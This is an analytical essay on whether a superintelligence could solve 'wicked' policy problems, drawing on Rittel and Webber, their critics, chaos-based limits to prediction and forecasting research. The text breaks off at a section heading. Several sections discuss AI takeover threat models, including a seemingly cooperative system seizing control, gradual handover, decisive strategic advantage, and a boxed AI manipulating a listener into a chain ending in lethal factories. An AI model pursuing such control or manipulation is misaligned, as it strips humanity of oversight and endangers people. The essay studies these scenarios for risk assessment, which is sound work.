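# Whether superintelligence can solve wicked policy problems, and what that implies for AI takeover

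## What is a wicked problem, and why might it limit a superintelligence?

A wicked problem is a policy problem with no definitive formulation, no stopping rule (a criterion for deciding when the problem is solved) and no agreed test of a solution. Urban poverty, street crime and climate change are common examples. The opposite is a tame problem, such as a chess problem or proving a theorem, which has a clear statement and a recognised test of success. Some writers on artificial intelligence infer that a machine far more intelligent than any human would still struggle to steer a society, and would therefore find it harder to take control of the world than many people fear. Whether this inference holds depends partly on what makes wicked problems hard.

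Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, planning theorists at the University of California, Berkeley, presented the idea of wicked problems at a scientific meeting in Boston in December 1969. They wrote it up as a working paper, *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1972), and published almost the same text in the journal *Policy Sciences* a year later. In the journal abstract, Rittel and Webber (1973) concluded that the search for a scientific basis for social policy "is bound to fail". By "wicked" they meant something like malignant or tricky, and they added that they were not accusing anyone of malice.

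### The planning ideal of the 1960s

Earlier planners worked on tasks that nearly everybody wanted done. They paved streets, piped clean water into houses, laid sewers and built schools, and Rittel and Webber call their record spectacular. Since people agreed on the goals, planners only had to work out how to achieve them with the fewest resources. By the late 1960s, they had mostly finished the relatively easy jobs, and Americans were protesting against the highways, renewal projects and welfare agencies that the same professions had designed.

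One response was to make goals explicit. In 1960 Charles Hitch, writing for the research institute RAND, urged analysts to examine their objectives as critically as their models. President Eisenhower's Commission on National Goals published its report the same year. Officials then tried to adopt PPBS, a budgeting system that required them to state the outcomes they wanted, and others tried to build social indicators, statistics meant to replace a description of the desired society. Rittel and Webber saw few successes in either effort.

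The underlying ideal was a government that ran as a continuous loop. Planners would look for goals, identify problems, forecast what they couldn't control, invent and simulate strategies, monitor the results, and use the errors to correct the next round. Rittel and Webber thought this system was unattainable and doubted whether it was even desirable. It closely resembles the job people imagine for an advanced AI in charge of a country, which is why their half-century-old paper on town planning is relevant here.

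Rittel and Webber were pessimistic for several reasons. Theory was too weak for decent forecasts, "our intelligence is insufficient to our tasks", and groups wanted different things, which made it impossible to pursue a single aim. A sufficiently intelligent machine would remove the second of these obstacles. But their larger claim was that planners had borrowed the methods of science and engineering for problems of a different nature. They listed ten properties that distinguish these problems.

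### Ten properties, with urban poverty as the example

The first property of a wicked problem, according to Rittel and Webber, is that it has no definitive formulation. They use poverty as an example. Poverty is partly low income, and a city government trying to reduce it has to ask where low income comes from. The cause may be a weak regional economy or a lack of skills in the workforce, and if it is skills, the problem includes the schools. If the cause is bad physical or mental health, the problem includes the clinics. Each diagnosis implies a remedy, so officials who decide that the city's mental health services are deficient have already decided to improve them. This disrupts the order that engineering textbooks prescribe, which is to understand the problem, gather information and then work out a solution, because which information matters depends on the solution the planner has in mind.

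Rittel and Webber apply the same point to mathematical optimisation, which makes it directly relevant to computers. An optimisation model needs a set of options, a set of constraints and a measure of performance. They argue that choosing these is the wicked part of the work, and that the search for the best option comes after somebody has tamed the problem.

The second property is that wicked problems have no stopping rule. A chess player can see when the game is over, but the city's planners have no such way to tell when they have finished dealing with poverty. Its causes can be traced endlessly through the rest of the economy and people's lives, so the city could always do more, and its planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience.

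The third is that people can judge a solution only as better or worse, not as right or wrong. When a chemist proposes a structure for a compound, other chemists can check whether it is correct. With a rent subsidy, tenants, landlords and taxpayers all have some claim to judge it, but they judge by different interests and values, and none of them has the authority to set the rule for deciding.

Even a single judge with settled values would face the fourth property, that a solution has no immediate or ultimate test. The subsidy might help its recipients this year, raise rents the next, and draw poorer families into the district the year after that. Such consequences continue more or less indefinitely. Some may outweigh the original benefit, and nobody can trace how they affect everyone.

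Wicked problems are hard to solve by trial and error because each trial has lasting consequences. A mathematician can discard any number of approaches without harming anyone, but a city that clears a slum and scatters its residents cannot put them back and try something else. Any attempt to undo the damage is a new wicked problem. Rittel and Webber's fifth property of wicked problems is that every solution is a "one-shot operation." Their examples are a freeway and an experimental curriculum whose effects follow the pupils into adult life.

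The sixth property is that planners have no complete list of possible solutions. Unlike chess, which has a finite set of rules, poverty policy has no list of permissible moves. The options might include cash grants, free buses, a higher minimum wage, childcare, or redrawing the poverty line so that fewer households fall below it. Rittel and Webber similarly point out that a government could reduce crime by repealing the laws that define it. There are always options that no one has thought of, and planners must judge whether to keep looking for them.

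The seventh property is that every wicked problem is "essentially unique". Two cities may be alike in many respects and still differ in one that matters more than the rest. Rittel and Webber warn a city building a subway against copying San Francisco's, because differences in commuters' habits may matter more than similarities in downtown layout. A job scheme that worked in one place may fail in another for similar reasons. They argue that social policy problems, unlike families of equations in mathematics, can't be grouped into classes that the same method solves.

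The eighth property is that a wicked problem has no natural level at which to intervene, because each problem may be a symptom of another. Poverty may be a symptom of poor schools, which may be a symptom of segregated housing. Intervening at a higher level is harder, but intervening at a lower level is more likely to make things worse. Their example is an office that computerises its procedures. This cuts costs but makes the organisation harder to reform, because the new system fixes the old structure in place. Similarly, a city that speeds up its welfare office may entrench the rules that needed changing.

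The ninth property, that the choice of explanation settles the choice of remedy, rests on the claim that evidence can't establish which explanation is correct. Suppose the city blames poverty on a lack of skills and expands job training, but over the following years the number of poor households still grows, only slightly more slowly than the population. Supporters of the training can say that poverty would have grown faster without it, that an unusual wave of newcomers distorted the figures, or that it is too early to tell. Nobody can rerun the same city without the training to check. Rittel and Webber conclude that people pick the explanation that best suits their intentions, and that an analyst's worldview is the strongest influence on the answer.

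Finally, the planner "has no right to be wrong", because planners are liable for how their actions affect people. Scientists, by contrast, propose hypotheses for others to refute, and their colleagues do not blame them if those hypotheses are refuted. The philosopher Karl Popper made this a principle of science.

### Limits of knowledge, action and agreement

The ten properties overlap a good deal. Sorting them by the obstacle they pose to the planner helps show what greater intelligence might change.

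| Limit | Properties, by number | For a city that wants to reduce poverty |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | No stopping rule (2), no test of a solution (4), no list of solutions (6), every case unique (7) | Officials do not know all the options, whether another city's results carry over, or how the effects of a scheme will add up |
| Action | One-shot attempts (5), every problem a symptom of another (8) | Clearance is irreversible, its effects spread to schools and rents, and landlords and residents adapt to it |
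| Agreement | No definitive formulation (1), better or worse instead of true or false (3), rival explanations (9), no right to be wrong (10) | Residents, employers and taxpayers disagree about what poverty is and whose losses count |

This grouping is rough, because the categories overlap. The lack of a stopping rule could also go under agreement, since people disagree about what is "good enough". The endless consequences that rule out a final test also make action risky.

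A more intelligent planner seems most likely to help with limits of knowledge. It would think of more options, notice the one difference between two cities that matters, and predict a plan's consequences further ahead. How much further is an empirical question, and the answer may vary with the kind of event.

It is less clear how much intelligence helps with limits of action. A planner who foresees more will make fewer mistakes, but foresight does not make demolishing a district reversible. People's responses to a plan can also cause trouble. For example, landlords who hear of a coming rent subsidy may raise rents before the first payment. Problems like this are reflexive, meaning that they change because people respond to a prediction about them or an attempt to solve them. Rittel and Webber do not list reflexivity as a separate property of wicked problems, though they describe how action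 at one point in a social network can cause worse trouble at another.

Limits of agreement arise when a problem is contested, meaning that the people affected disagree about what is wrong or what would count as better. Rittel and Webber suspected that these were the most wicked difficulties. They knew of no theory that identifies the best state of a society or the best distribution of what it produces, and they expected disagreements to sharpen as populations grew more diverse and one group's gain more often became another's loss. They wrote that relying on expert judgement might make the reasons for a policy more explicit without making the outcome better, because the expert is also a player in a political game and has a private vision of the good to promote. If they are right, the same applies to an artificial expert, unless greater intelligence can settle disagreements about values as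 well as facts.

Vermaas, in *The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber's Dilemmas*, also offers a later reading of the paper, on which the dilemmas arise from the institutions planners work in. On this reading, better administrative frameworks or methods cannot resolve wicked problems, and officials would do better to treat public opposition as a chance to learn. A more intelligent planner in the same institutions would then do little better than the present one. The argument has less force against an agent that could replace those institutions. Rittel and Webber's planner is a public servant with limited authority and a duty to everyone affected, and at least some of the ten properties, most clearly the last, depend on that position. Rittel and Webber also call it morally objectionable to tame a wicked problem prematurely, which implies that someone with fewer scruples could do it.

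### How far AI has gone with tame problems

Rittel and Webber contrasted wicked problems with tame ones, such as solving an equation, analysing the structure of an unknown compound, or forcing checkmate in five moves. In each, the goal is clear, and so is whether it has been met. Computers overtook the best human chess players in the 1990s, and by late 2026 AI had also advanced very far in mathematics. In October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced proofs of the local smoothing conjecture, a central problem about the behaviour of waves, and of the Kakeya conjecture in geometry. It also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how hard certain computing tasks must be. A month later the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis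 in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians had verified the whole proof by the next day, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

Efforts to reduce poverty have no equivalent of that kind of verification. Such verification also helps explain why progress on theorems has been so fast. When a machine can test an attempt conclusively and with little effort, it can make many attempts, discard the failures and learn from the rest, and the failures harm nobody. By Rittel and Webber's fourth and fifth properties, social policy has no final test, and each attempt has consequences. Success with theorems is therefore weak evidence that AI would succeed against poverty. It is also weak evidence that AI would fail, since better thinking can still help with a problem that lacks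 a perfect test.

### Superintelligence, takeover and decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) shaped much of the later debate, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. This definition leaves open whether the machine outperforms each human individually or all humans together. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2026), a survey of expert views by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, shows that both uses are current. The difference matters considerably for wicked problems, because governments, markets and universities already pool the thinking of millions of people, and poverty persists. A machine that only outperformed the best single planner would be joining a large collective effort that has not succeeded so far.

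In an AI takeover, one or more AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. The scenarios that Amadori and colleagues collect range from a sudden seizure of control by a single system that had seemed cooperative to a gradual takeover, in which people cede control as AI systems replace them in economic, political and social roles. Proponents find these scenarios plausible because they expect that a superintelligence would far surpass humans at strategic planning and could outmanoeuvre any attempt to contain it. Many also expect it to be extraordinarily persuasive. Others expect people to remain in command of the superintelligence, and think the first state or company to build it would gain the same strategic superiority and could also use new weapons, cyberattacks and automated industry.

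Such a scenario ends with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world against all opposition. Whether an agent has one depends on its surroundings. According to the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because a ruler may have to withstand future attacks as well as present ones. An AI that wrecked civilisation and perished in the attempt would not have had a decisive strategic advantage. An argument that lowers the estimated risk of takeover could therefore leave the risk of destruction unchanged.

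Amadori and colleagues group the many people who doubt the takeover scenarios under the "replacement doctrine", the view that AI will take over much human work while states, economies and the balance of power remain recognisable. Some hold this view because they expect slow technical progress. The argument from wicked problems, if it works, would support the doctrine even if progress is fast.

### The argument to be tested

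Falk's short essay *The hard problems for superintelligence* is a plain modern statement of that argument's starting point. Falk defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems, and concedes that this oversimplifies. Falk observes that people liken superintelligence to a god, but not all gods are omnipotent. The Greek and Norse gods had immense powers and still did not always get their way. Falk thinks more intelligence probably helps with any problem, but with some the help is negligible. The kind of AI now under development has a much better chance of proving new theorems than of making peace between Israel and Palestine, and it is better at identifying diseases than at getting patients to take their medicine.

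Falk sorts the hard cases into four kinds: coordination problems, such as climate change or a US-China agreement on AI safety; changes of habit, such as diet and smoking; changes of value, as in religious conflicts; and problems of distribution, where somebody has to give up a privilege. Hardly any of these are hard because we lack knowledge. We already have the technology to end starvation, as Falk says, and smokers do not lack information. The essay relies almost entirely on the limits of action and agreement. That is probably the stronger argument, since a lack of knowledge is the limit we would most expect a superintelligence to overcome.

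In another of Falk's examples, the podcaster Nathan Labenz asked Liron Shapira, host of *Doom Debates*, whether a superintelligence could have changed the outcome of the 2024 American presidential election, and Shapira answered that of course it could. Falk finds this much less obvious, because cunning opponents, chance events or the inertia of the crowd might thwart a machine that was less than omnipotent. Falk may be right, but an election has a date, a count and a winner, so winning one is difficult without being wicked in Rittel and Webber's sense. The example shows how easy it is to confuse difficult problems with wicked ones when the subject turns from policy to power.

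Falk stops short of saying that takeover is unlikely, and in fact warns that an AI with superhuman skill at persuasion and manipulation might bring even the hard problems within reach, in ways that could be deeply unsafe. To get from the essay's claim to a conclusion about takeover takes a further premise. Laid out in full, the argument runs:

1. Greater intelligence does not solve wicked problems.
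2. Taking and keeping power requires solving wicked problems.
3. So a superintelligence would have less power than takeover scenarios assume.

To be testable, the first premise has to be restated as a claim about returns to intelligence, meaning how much better an outcome becomes when the agent pursuing it becomes more intelligent. The claim is that these returns are small on wicked problems, so that a superintelligent city government would leave roughly as much poverty as a competent human one. If solving a problem instead means finishing with it, the premise is true by definition and we learn nothing about AI from it, because a wicked problem has no stopping rule and Rittel and Webber say that social problems are never solved, only "re-solved" again and again. The restated claim could be true for some of the ten properties and false for others. It also depends on headroom, the gap between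 the best human performance and the best possible. If that gap is small, even a superintelligence could not do much better than people.

The premise about power needs much more attention than it has had. An AI might be unable to reduce poverty in a single city and still control the police, the power stations and the banks, in which case its failure with poverty would not protect anyone. But keeping power might depend on the consent of many people with conflicting demands, and then the difficulty of getting them to agree would limit a ruler as much as it limits a planner. The answer may differ between a sudden seizure of power and a gradual handover, since people who give up control step by step presumably do so because the machines seem to be running things well.

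The conclusion needs both premises, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other, so they have to be tested separately. Studies of forecasting, social programmes, collective choice and persuasion bear mainly on the returns to intelligence. The premise about what power requires depends on how people have gained and kept power, and on what an AI would need from the humans around it. The first question, though, is whether wicked problems are a distinct kind of problem, since some critics hold that they are only harder ones.

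## Are wicked problems a distinct kind, or only harder ones?

Rittel and Webber drew a sharp line between tame and wicked problems. If every wicked problem had features that no amount of thinking could remove, greater intelligence would fail by definition, and the first premise of the takeover argument would need no evidence. But if wickedness is a matter of degree, intelligence might make a problem less wicked, and anyone who relies on the premise has to show case by case that it would not. Most critics of the concept say wickedness comes in degrees, and a few want to drop the word.

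### A list that fits everything or almost nothing

Ruhl and Salzman (2020) report in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a law review's issue on wicked problems, that 2,969 publications in one large index of academic journals had cited the 1973 article by 2019. Legal scholars had used the term in more than 400 articles, on subjects as varied as food waste, maritime security and hazing in college sororities. Most writers who cite the article describe the concept in a sentence or two and do nothing more with it. The political scientist Guy Peters, whom Ruhl and Salzman quote, calls this a fad and finds that few problems meet the full definition.

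Peters and Tarpey then surveyed policy experts for *Are wicked problems really so wicked?* (2019). The experts thought that few policy problems, if any, had all the attributes on the list. In a pilot for the survey, specialists on government had rated environmental and social problems at around 4.5 on a scale of wickedness from 1 to 7. They rated the environmental problems no higher than the social ones, although climate change is the standard example of a wicked problem. Surveys like these measure what experts believe, and some respondents may have taken "wicked" to mean merely "difficult". Still, if wicked problems were a distinct class, we would expect the experts to recognise more of them.

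Part of the trouble is that the criteria for wicked problems are loosely worded. Suppose a city introduces a parking charge and repeals it a month later. On a strict reading, the charge was a one-shot operation because a shop may have closed in the meantime, but every policy is one-shot in that sense. On a looser reading, the city simply undid its mistake. In the Institute for Futures Studies' *The wicked, wicked problems*, the philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Joe Roussos argue that the whole list of criteria has this flaw, and that the definition covers all societal problems if read broadly and almost none if read narrowly.

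They also think Rittel and Webber had a crude picture of science. Natural scientists, too, work on questions that are hard to define and test, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and their modelling choices have moral and political consequences. Since the 1960s, social scientists have developed better ways to measure what a policy does, including field experiments on poverty. The better measurement matters more here. If a problem counted as wicked in 1973 partly because nobody could measure the effects of a remedy, then better methods have made it less wicked, and a more intelligent researcher might make it less wicked still.

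Termeer, Dewulf and Biesbroek (2019), in *A critical assessment of the wicked problem concept*, are more sympathetic. They say that the concept has inspired research in many fields as well as causing confusion. In a passage that Ruhl and Salzman quote, they suggest reading the ten claims as arguments against purely rational planning, and say later writers mistook these arguments for the defining features of a type of problem. This seems right, and it explains why so few problems pass all ten tests, since an argument against overconfident planners can be sound even if some of its points don't apply to a particular case.

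### Structured and unstructured problems

In *Problematizing 'wickedness'* (2018), Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe reject the concept outright, arguing that the policy sciences already had better ways of describing public problems before Rittel and Webber. They build partly on the distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems drawn by Herbert Simon, a founder of both artificial intelligence and the modern study of organisations. In *The politicality of problem structuring*, Hoppe and Turnbull explain that a well-structured problem has a solution so dependable that solving it is like doing a school exercise. Simon thought most problems start out ill-structured. Over many years, professionals turn some of them into exercises by breaking them into parts and adding constraints.

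Some of the problems we call tame today may once have looked wicked. Rittel and Webber counted sewers among the easy jobs that planners had finished, but in 1840s London people disagreed about whether cholera came from water or foul air, and about who should pay for drains. An engineer can now work out the size of a pipe from a formula because earlier generations settled those disputes.

Hoppe sorts problems by how certain people are of the relevant knowledge and how far they agree on norms and values. A structured problem has both certainty and agreement, and an unstructured problem has neither. In one of the two mixed types, people agree on the aim but don't know how to achieve it, which is roughly the case with preventing dementia. In the other, they know how to do something but disagree about whether to do it, as with assisted dying, where the medical procedure is well understood. A superintelligence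 could clearly help by finding a way to prevent dementia, but it would have much less to discover about assisted dying.

Hoppe and Turnbull go further than sorting problems. They hold that a problem is a judgement people make about the gap between how things are and how they ought to be, so it has no fixed properties that could make it wicked. The same set of connected problems may seem unstructured now and structured later, until a surprise or a shift in power makes it seem unstructured again. On their account, a problem is hard mainly because of the political distance between the people inquiring into it. Practitioners reduce that distance by splitting the problem into smaller questions and negotiating partial answers. But Hoppe and Turnbull think dominant groups also often make a problem look structured by suppressing everyone else's view of it, so a problem can look solved because one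 group has power over the others.

Their account gives too little weight to the physical world, however. People can redefine poverty, but they can't negotiate with the atmosphere.

### Super wicked problems

That point is central to Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012), in *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*. They remark that the original concept arguably describes most policy problems, and they mark out a narrower class with climate change as its prototype. A super wicked problem has four further features:

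- Time is running out. Supporters of universal health care in the United States failed in 1993 and could try again under President Obama. Climate campaigners who lose may not get another chance, because the damage accumulates while they regroup.
- The people trying to end the problem are also causing it. Everyone who campaigns to cut emissions also produces some.
- No central authority is strong enough to deal with it. Governments have to coordinate with one another and across many industries.
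- Policies discount the future irrationally. Governments put off the costs even when they know that delay is dangerous, much as smokers do.

These features concern deadlines, incentives and institutions, and none of them depends on how hard the problem is to understand. Some could change while the chemistry of the atmosphere stayed the same. A world government, for example, would remove the lack of central authority. So a problem can be super wicked for today's governments and less so for an agent with more power, even if that agent is no more intelligent.

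Levin and colleagues recommend measures that are hard to reverse and that gain supporters as they spread, over a single sweeping law that most people would resist. They compare this to a smoker who pays a friend on Monday to hide the cigarettes on Thursday. Designing such measures requires predicting which groups will come to depend on a policy, and a better planner could presumably design better ones.

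### Is anything a wicked problem?

*Wicked Problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the argument that wickedness is a matter of degree to its limit and claims that nothing is a wicked problem. It says that almost everything seems to qualify by the usual criteria, including conversation, time management and cooking, where no two ingredients are exactly the same. It then suggests a way round each criterion. Someone facing a problem that seems unique can look for similar cases or break it into familiar parts. Someone who gets only one attempt can build a model and practise on that, and someone without a stopping rule can invent one, because "even a fake stopping rule is good enough for your purposes".

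A commenter objected that cooking was the wrong example and suggested instead a single meal for a hall of people, on a limited budget, when some guests are vegetarian, some have allergies and others badly want a particular dish. The commenter asked how anyone can choose a stopping rule when people disagree about what the problem is.

This is a good reply, and it shows where the post's advice applies. A person can decide how much money is enough for their own life because nobody else needs to agree, but a city council can't decide how much poverty is acceptable that way. The advice would work for a whole city only if one agent could impose its stopping rule on everybody else, as someone who has seized power might.

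Defenders of the concept put this conflict at its centre. The political scientist Brian Head, in *Forty years of wicked problems literature* (2019), argues that differences of value need argument and conflict resolution because more data cannot settle them. He accepts that wickedness lies on a continuum, and says governments should show that they are managing a problem well instead of promising to solve it. *Wicked tendencies in policy problems* (2017), by Newman and Head, examines climate change, genetically modified food and hydraulic fracturing, three debates in which scientific knowledge plays a large part. It similarly concludes that any policy problem can show wicked tendencies, however much scientific information officials have.

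Their conclusion counts against the hope that an AI could end such disputes by supplying more facts. It applies less to an AI that invents things, because an invention can change the options people are arguing over and may remove their reason to argue.

### A grid for degrees of wickedness

John Alford and Brian Head published a grid in 2017 that helps separate these cases. *Wicked and less wicked problems* (2021), a research brief from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG), explains the grid. The vertical axis shows how well decision-makers understand the problem and its solution. The horizontal axis shows whether the people involved share their knowledge and whether their interests conflict. The table shows roughly where two contrasting problems, ozone depletion and drug policy, fall on the grid.

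| | Shared knowledge, shared interests | Scattered knowledge, broad agreement | Scattered knowledge, conflicting interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither problem nor solution clear** | | | Drug policy (the most wicked corner) |
| **Problem clear, solution unclear** | | | Ozone depletion, late 1970s |
| **Problem and solution clear** | Tame problems | Ozone depletion, 1990s | |

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed the evidence, and for many uses they had no ready substitute. An agreement would need rival companies to cooperate, as well as rich and poor countries. Yet in 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, governments signed the Montreal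 Protocol, which limited production of the gases. Companies developed replacements, richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change, and eventually every member of the United Nations joined. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

The substitutes moved the problem down the grid by providing a solution. They also moved it to the left, because the conflict of interests shrank once companies could sell the new chemicals and consumers could keep their refrigerators. The prospect of regulation contributed by giving companies a reason to look for substitutes. But some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments had to agree in 2016 to cut those as well.

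Drug policy has not followed this path. Head lists drug control among the enduring problems of national and local government. Doctors have had effective tools for decades, such as methadone for opioid addiction and naloxone for overdoses, but people disagree about whether the main problem is addiction, crime or the drug laws themselves. Oregon voters decriminalised the possession of small amounts of drugs in 2020, and the legislature made it a crime again in 2024. Technical fixes have also had unintended effects. When the maker of the painkiller OxyContin made its pills harder to crush in 2010, some users switched to heroin.

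A substitute would settle less in drug policy than it did in refrigeration. People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and did not care which gas kept it cold. Many drug users want the intoxication itself, which some opponents of drug use object to, so a safer drug with the same effect would leave part of the dispute unresolved. It would still save lives, as would a treatment that reliably ended cravings in people who want to quit. A superintelligence might therefore greatly reduce the harm from drugs without ending the dispute over drug policy.

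These placements are disputable, since a doctor might well say that the nature of addiction is clear and move drug policy down a row. They also rely on hindsight. In the late 1970s, nobody could have used the grid to predict that new chemicals would solve ozone depletion while drug abuse would remain unsolved. The vertical axis shows what decision-makers know at the time, so a problem's position today is weak evidence of how it would look to a far more intelligent agent.

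Alford and Head list conditions that make a problem more wicked, and they distinguish a lack of knowledge from a problem whose nature or solution is unknowable. A superintelligence could fill gaps in knowledge, and it could gather what is scattered among many people if they let it, but it could not discover what is unknowable. The other conditions are a tangled technical structure, misleading ways of framing what people know, conflicting interests, and an imbalance of power that lets some parties overwhelm the rest.

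A newer typology by Lazo, Kerstens and Greco drops the word "wicked" and keeps two dimensions, the complexity of the system and the divergence among stakeholders. ANZSOG's *Beyond wickedness in policy problems* (2026) illustrates it with the COVID-19 pandemic, which contained problems of every type. Delivering food to vulnerable people during a lockdown was fairly tame. Allocating hospital resources involved a complex system but little disagreement. Remote-work rules were simpler but more contentious, and protecting the public's mental health was both complex and contentious. A superintelligent adviser might have been extremely useful to the hospitals and of little help with the disputes over remote work, so asking whether it could have "solved the pandemic" is too broad a question to be useful.

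We can test each source of difficulty in a different way. If the difficulty is that nobody can foresee a policy's effects, we can score forecasts against events and see whether the best forecasters do much better than the rest. If it is not knowing what works, we can measure how much programmes improve when officials have better evidence. If it is conflict, we can give people the same facts and measure how much disagreement remains.

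## How far can social events be predicted?

A forecast can go wrong because the forecaster is not good enough, or because the information that would improve it is unavailable. Suppose a housing office wants to know which tenants will fall behind on rent next year. Its analysts may overlook a pattern in their own records that a more intelligent analyst would find. But some tenants will miss payments because they break a leg in March, and last year's records contain no trace of that. Other information exists but nobody has collected it, such as which tenants have savings. An intelligent agent could collect it, if people let it.

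A superintelligence would foresee far more than we do if today's forecasting errors come mostly from poor reasoning, but not if they come mostly from rare, decisive facts missing from the available data.

### Chaos and pinball

No forecaster, however intelligent, could eliminate every error. Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos theory to argue this in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small uncertainties about the present grow exponentially with time. Simulations of the atmosphere are fairly reliable for a few days, but after about ten days they are less accurate than a guess based on the local historical climate.

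Heninger (2023) works through a simpler case in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. Three round disks, each with a radius of 2 centimetres, stand 5 centimetres apart on a flat table, and a ball bounces between them without friction. If two balls travel on parallel paths a tiny distance apart, they hit the curved disk at slightly different angles and leave in slightly different directions, so the gap between them widens before they reach the next disk. Heninger shows that the gap grows at each collision by a factor of at least 2L/R, where L is the distance between the disks and R is their radius. Here, 2L/R is 5.

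After N collisions, an initial error has grown by a factor of at least 5^N. If we know the ball's position to a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, we can forecast about seven collisions before the error reaches one centimetre, which is 100,000 times larger (5^7 is about 78,000). Measuring a thousand times more precisely gains us only about four more collisions, because 5^4 is 625. We can't improve by another factor of a thousand, because we are already at the size of an atom, where quantum mechanics makes the ball's velocity less certain the more exactly we fix its position. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces.

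This result is strong but narrow, and nobody has shown that a city's economy multiplies errors the way a pinball table does. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system may be predictable when its exact path is not, much as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn without knowing which. They add that a superintelligence might find regularities that we have missed. In some systems, though, even the statistics change unpredictably. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, but they say that how it affects what people do is still partly unsolved.

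Critics of the argument accept its arithmetic but not the conclusions people draw from it, because an agent can get what it wants from a system without predicting it far ahead. Heninger describes how professional pinball players catch the ball with a flipper, then send it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to them, so that it spends little time among the disks. Someone who can touch the ball after every bounce doesn't need to predict 12 bounces ahead. Engineers likewise hold turbulent plasma in place inside experimental fusion reactors by adjusting the magnets faster than the disturbances grow. An agent without such control can still prepare for several outcomes, as a river town builds levees without knowing the year of the next flood. If the argument ruled out planning in general, it would also rule out human planning, which has had some success in the same chaotic world.

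The reply is convincing about what an agent can achieve, but chaos does count against one kind of takeover story. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes a version in which an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes the tone of voice its listener uses with the next person. This starts a chain of events, too intricate for humans to follow, that ends with factories that kill everyone. No intelligence could foresee such a chain. An AI could, however, choose a plan with fewer fragile steps and correct it along the way. A city government often can't do that. When it clears a slum, it gets one attempt, and by the time the effects are visible it is too late to correct them.

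### Predicting the lives of children

Pinball shows that prediction has limits, but we need data to find out how close we are to them when predicting people's lives. The best-known attempt is the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest whose results the Princeton sociologist Matthew Salganik published in 2020 with more than a hundred co-authors. It used data from a study that followed thousands of American children born around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers visited the families five times between the child's birth and ninth birthday, and the contest file held nearly 13,000 variables on each of 4,242 families.

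The organisers gave every team this file, along with the results of a later visit, when the children were 15, for half of the families. The teams had to predict six of those results for families whose answers they had not seen. Two were the child's school grades and "grit", a measure of perseverance. The other four were whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it had suffered, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had joined a training programme.

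The organisers scored predictions from 160 teams by the share of the variation between families that each model explained, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone. The best models explained about a fifth of the variation in hardship and grades, and about a twentieth for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple regression that used four variables. The teams used very different methods, yet tended to make their largest errors on the same families.

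If better reasoning were all that was missing, we would expect the more sophisticated methods to predict much better than the simpler ones, and they hardly did. But the teams had data on only about 2,100 families, with six times as many variables, so all of them could easily have missed a subtle pattern. Ian Lundberg, Salganik and several colleagues interviewed 40 of the families at length and published an explanation of the errors in 2024. Some important events happened after the last survey the teams could use. Other influences were left out of the survey or measured badly. Some of the error also came from having too few families to learn from.

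A superintelligence with the same data could reduce only the errors due to imperfect learning. With better surveys, it could also reduce those due to missing or poor measurement. Even then, it would not know when a child is nine that a parent will be in a car crash four years later.

Newer projects use far more data, along with the methods behind language models. In Denmark, Germans Savcisens, Sune Lehmann and colleagues treated each life as a sequence of events, like the words in a text, and trained a model on national records of jobs, incomes and medical diagnoses. It predicted early deaths better than older methods. Salganik and others have turned Dutch government records into written "books of life" that a language model can process. Datasets this large help with the shortage of examples, but a national register contains little about a child's friendships or an encouraging teacher. We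 also can't infer from success in predicting deaths how well the same approach would predict grades.

For a city that wants to reduce poverty, the low scores matter most when the city tries to identify which families will need help. The city may still be able to predict how many families a recession would push into hardship, and that might be enough to set a budget.

### How to score a forecast

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from experts on politics and economics, then waited to see which came true. According to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the experts were barely better than random guessing. Tetlock later found a small group of people who were much better, and called them superforecasters.

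Researchers usually compare forecasters by the Brier score. The forecaster gives an event a probability between 0 and 1, and the score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gave a candidate an 80% chance scores 0.04 if the candidate wins and 0.64 if the candidate loses. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25.

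The Brier score also allows us to state the difference between a poor forecaster and missing information exactly. Let p be the probability that someone would reach by making perfect use of all the information available, and q the probability that the forecaster actually gives. On average, the forecaster will score:

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The squared difference between the forecast q and the true probability p is the forecaster's own error, and more skill can reduce it to zero. The other term, p(1 − p), stays the same whatever the forecaster does. If p is 0.7, a perfect forecaster still averages a score of 0.21. An overconfident one who says 0.9 averages 0.25, which is no better than someone who always says 50%. We observe only the total score and never p itself, so a mediocre score could come from bad forecasting or from hard questions.

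### AI systems against superforecasters

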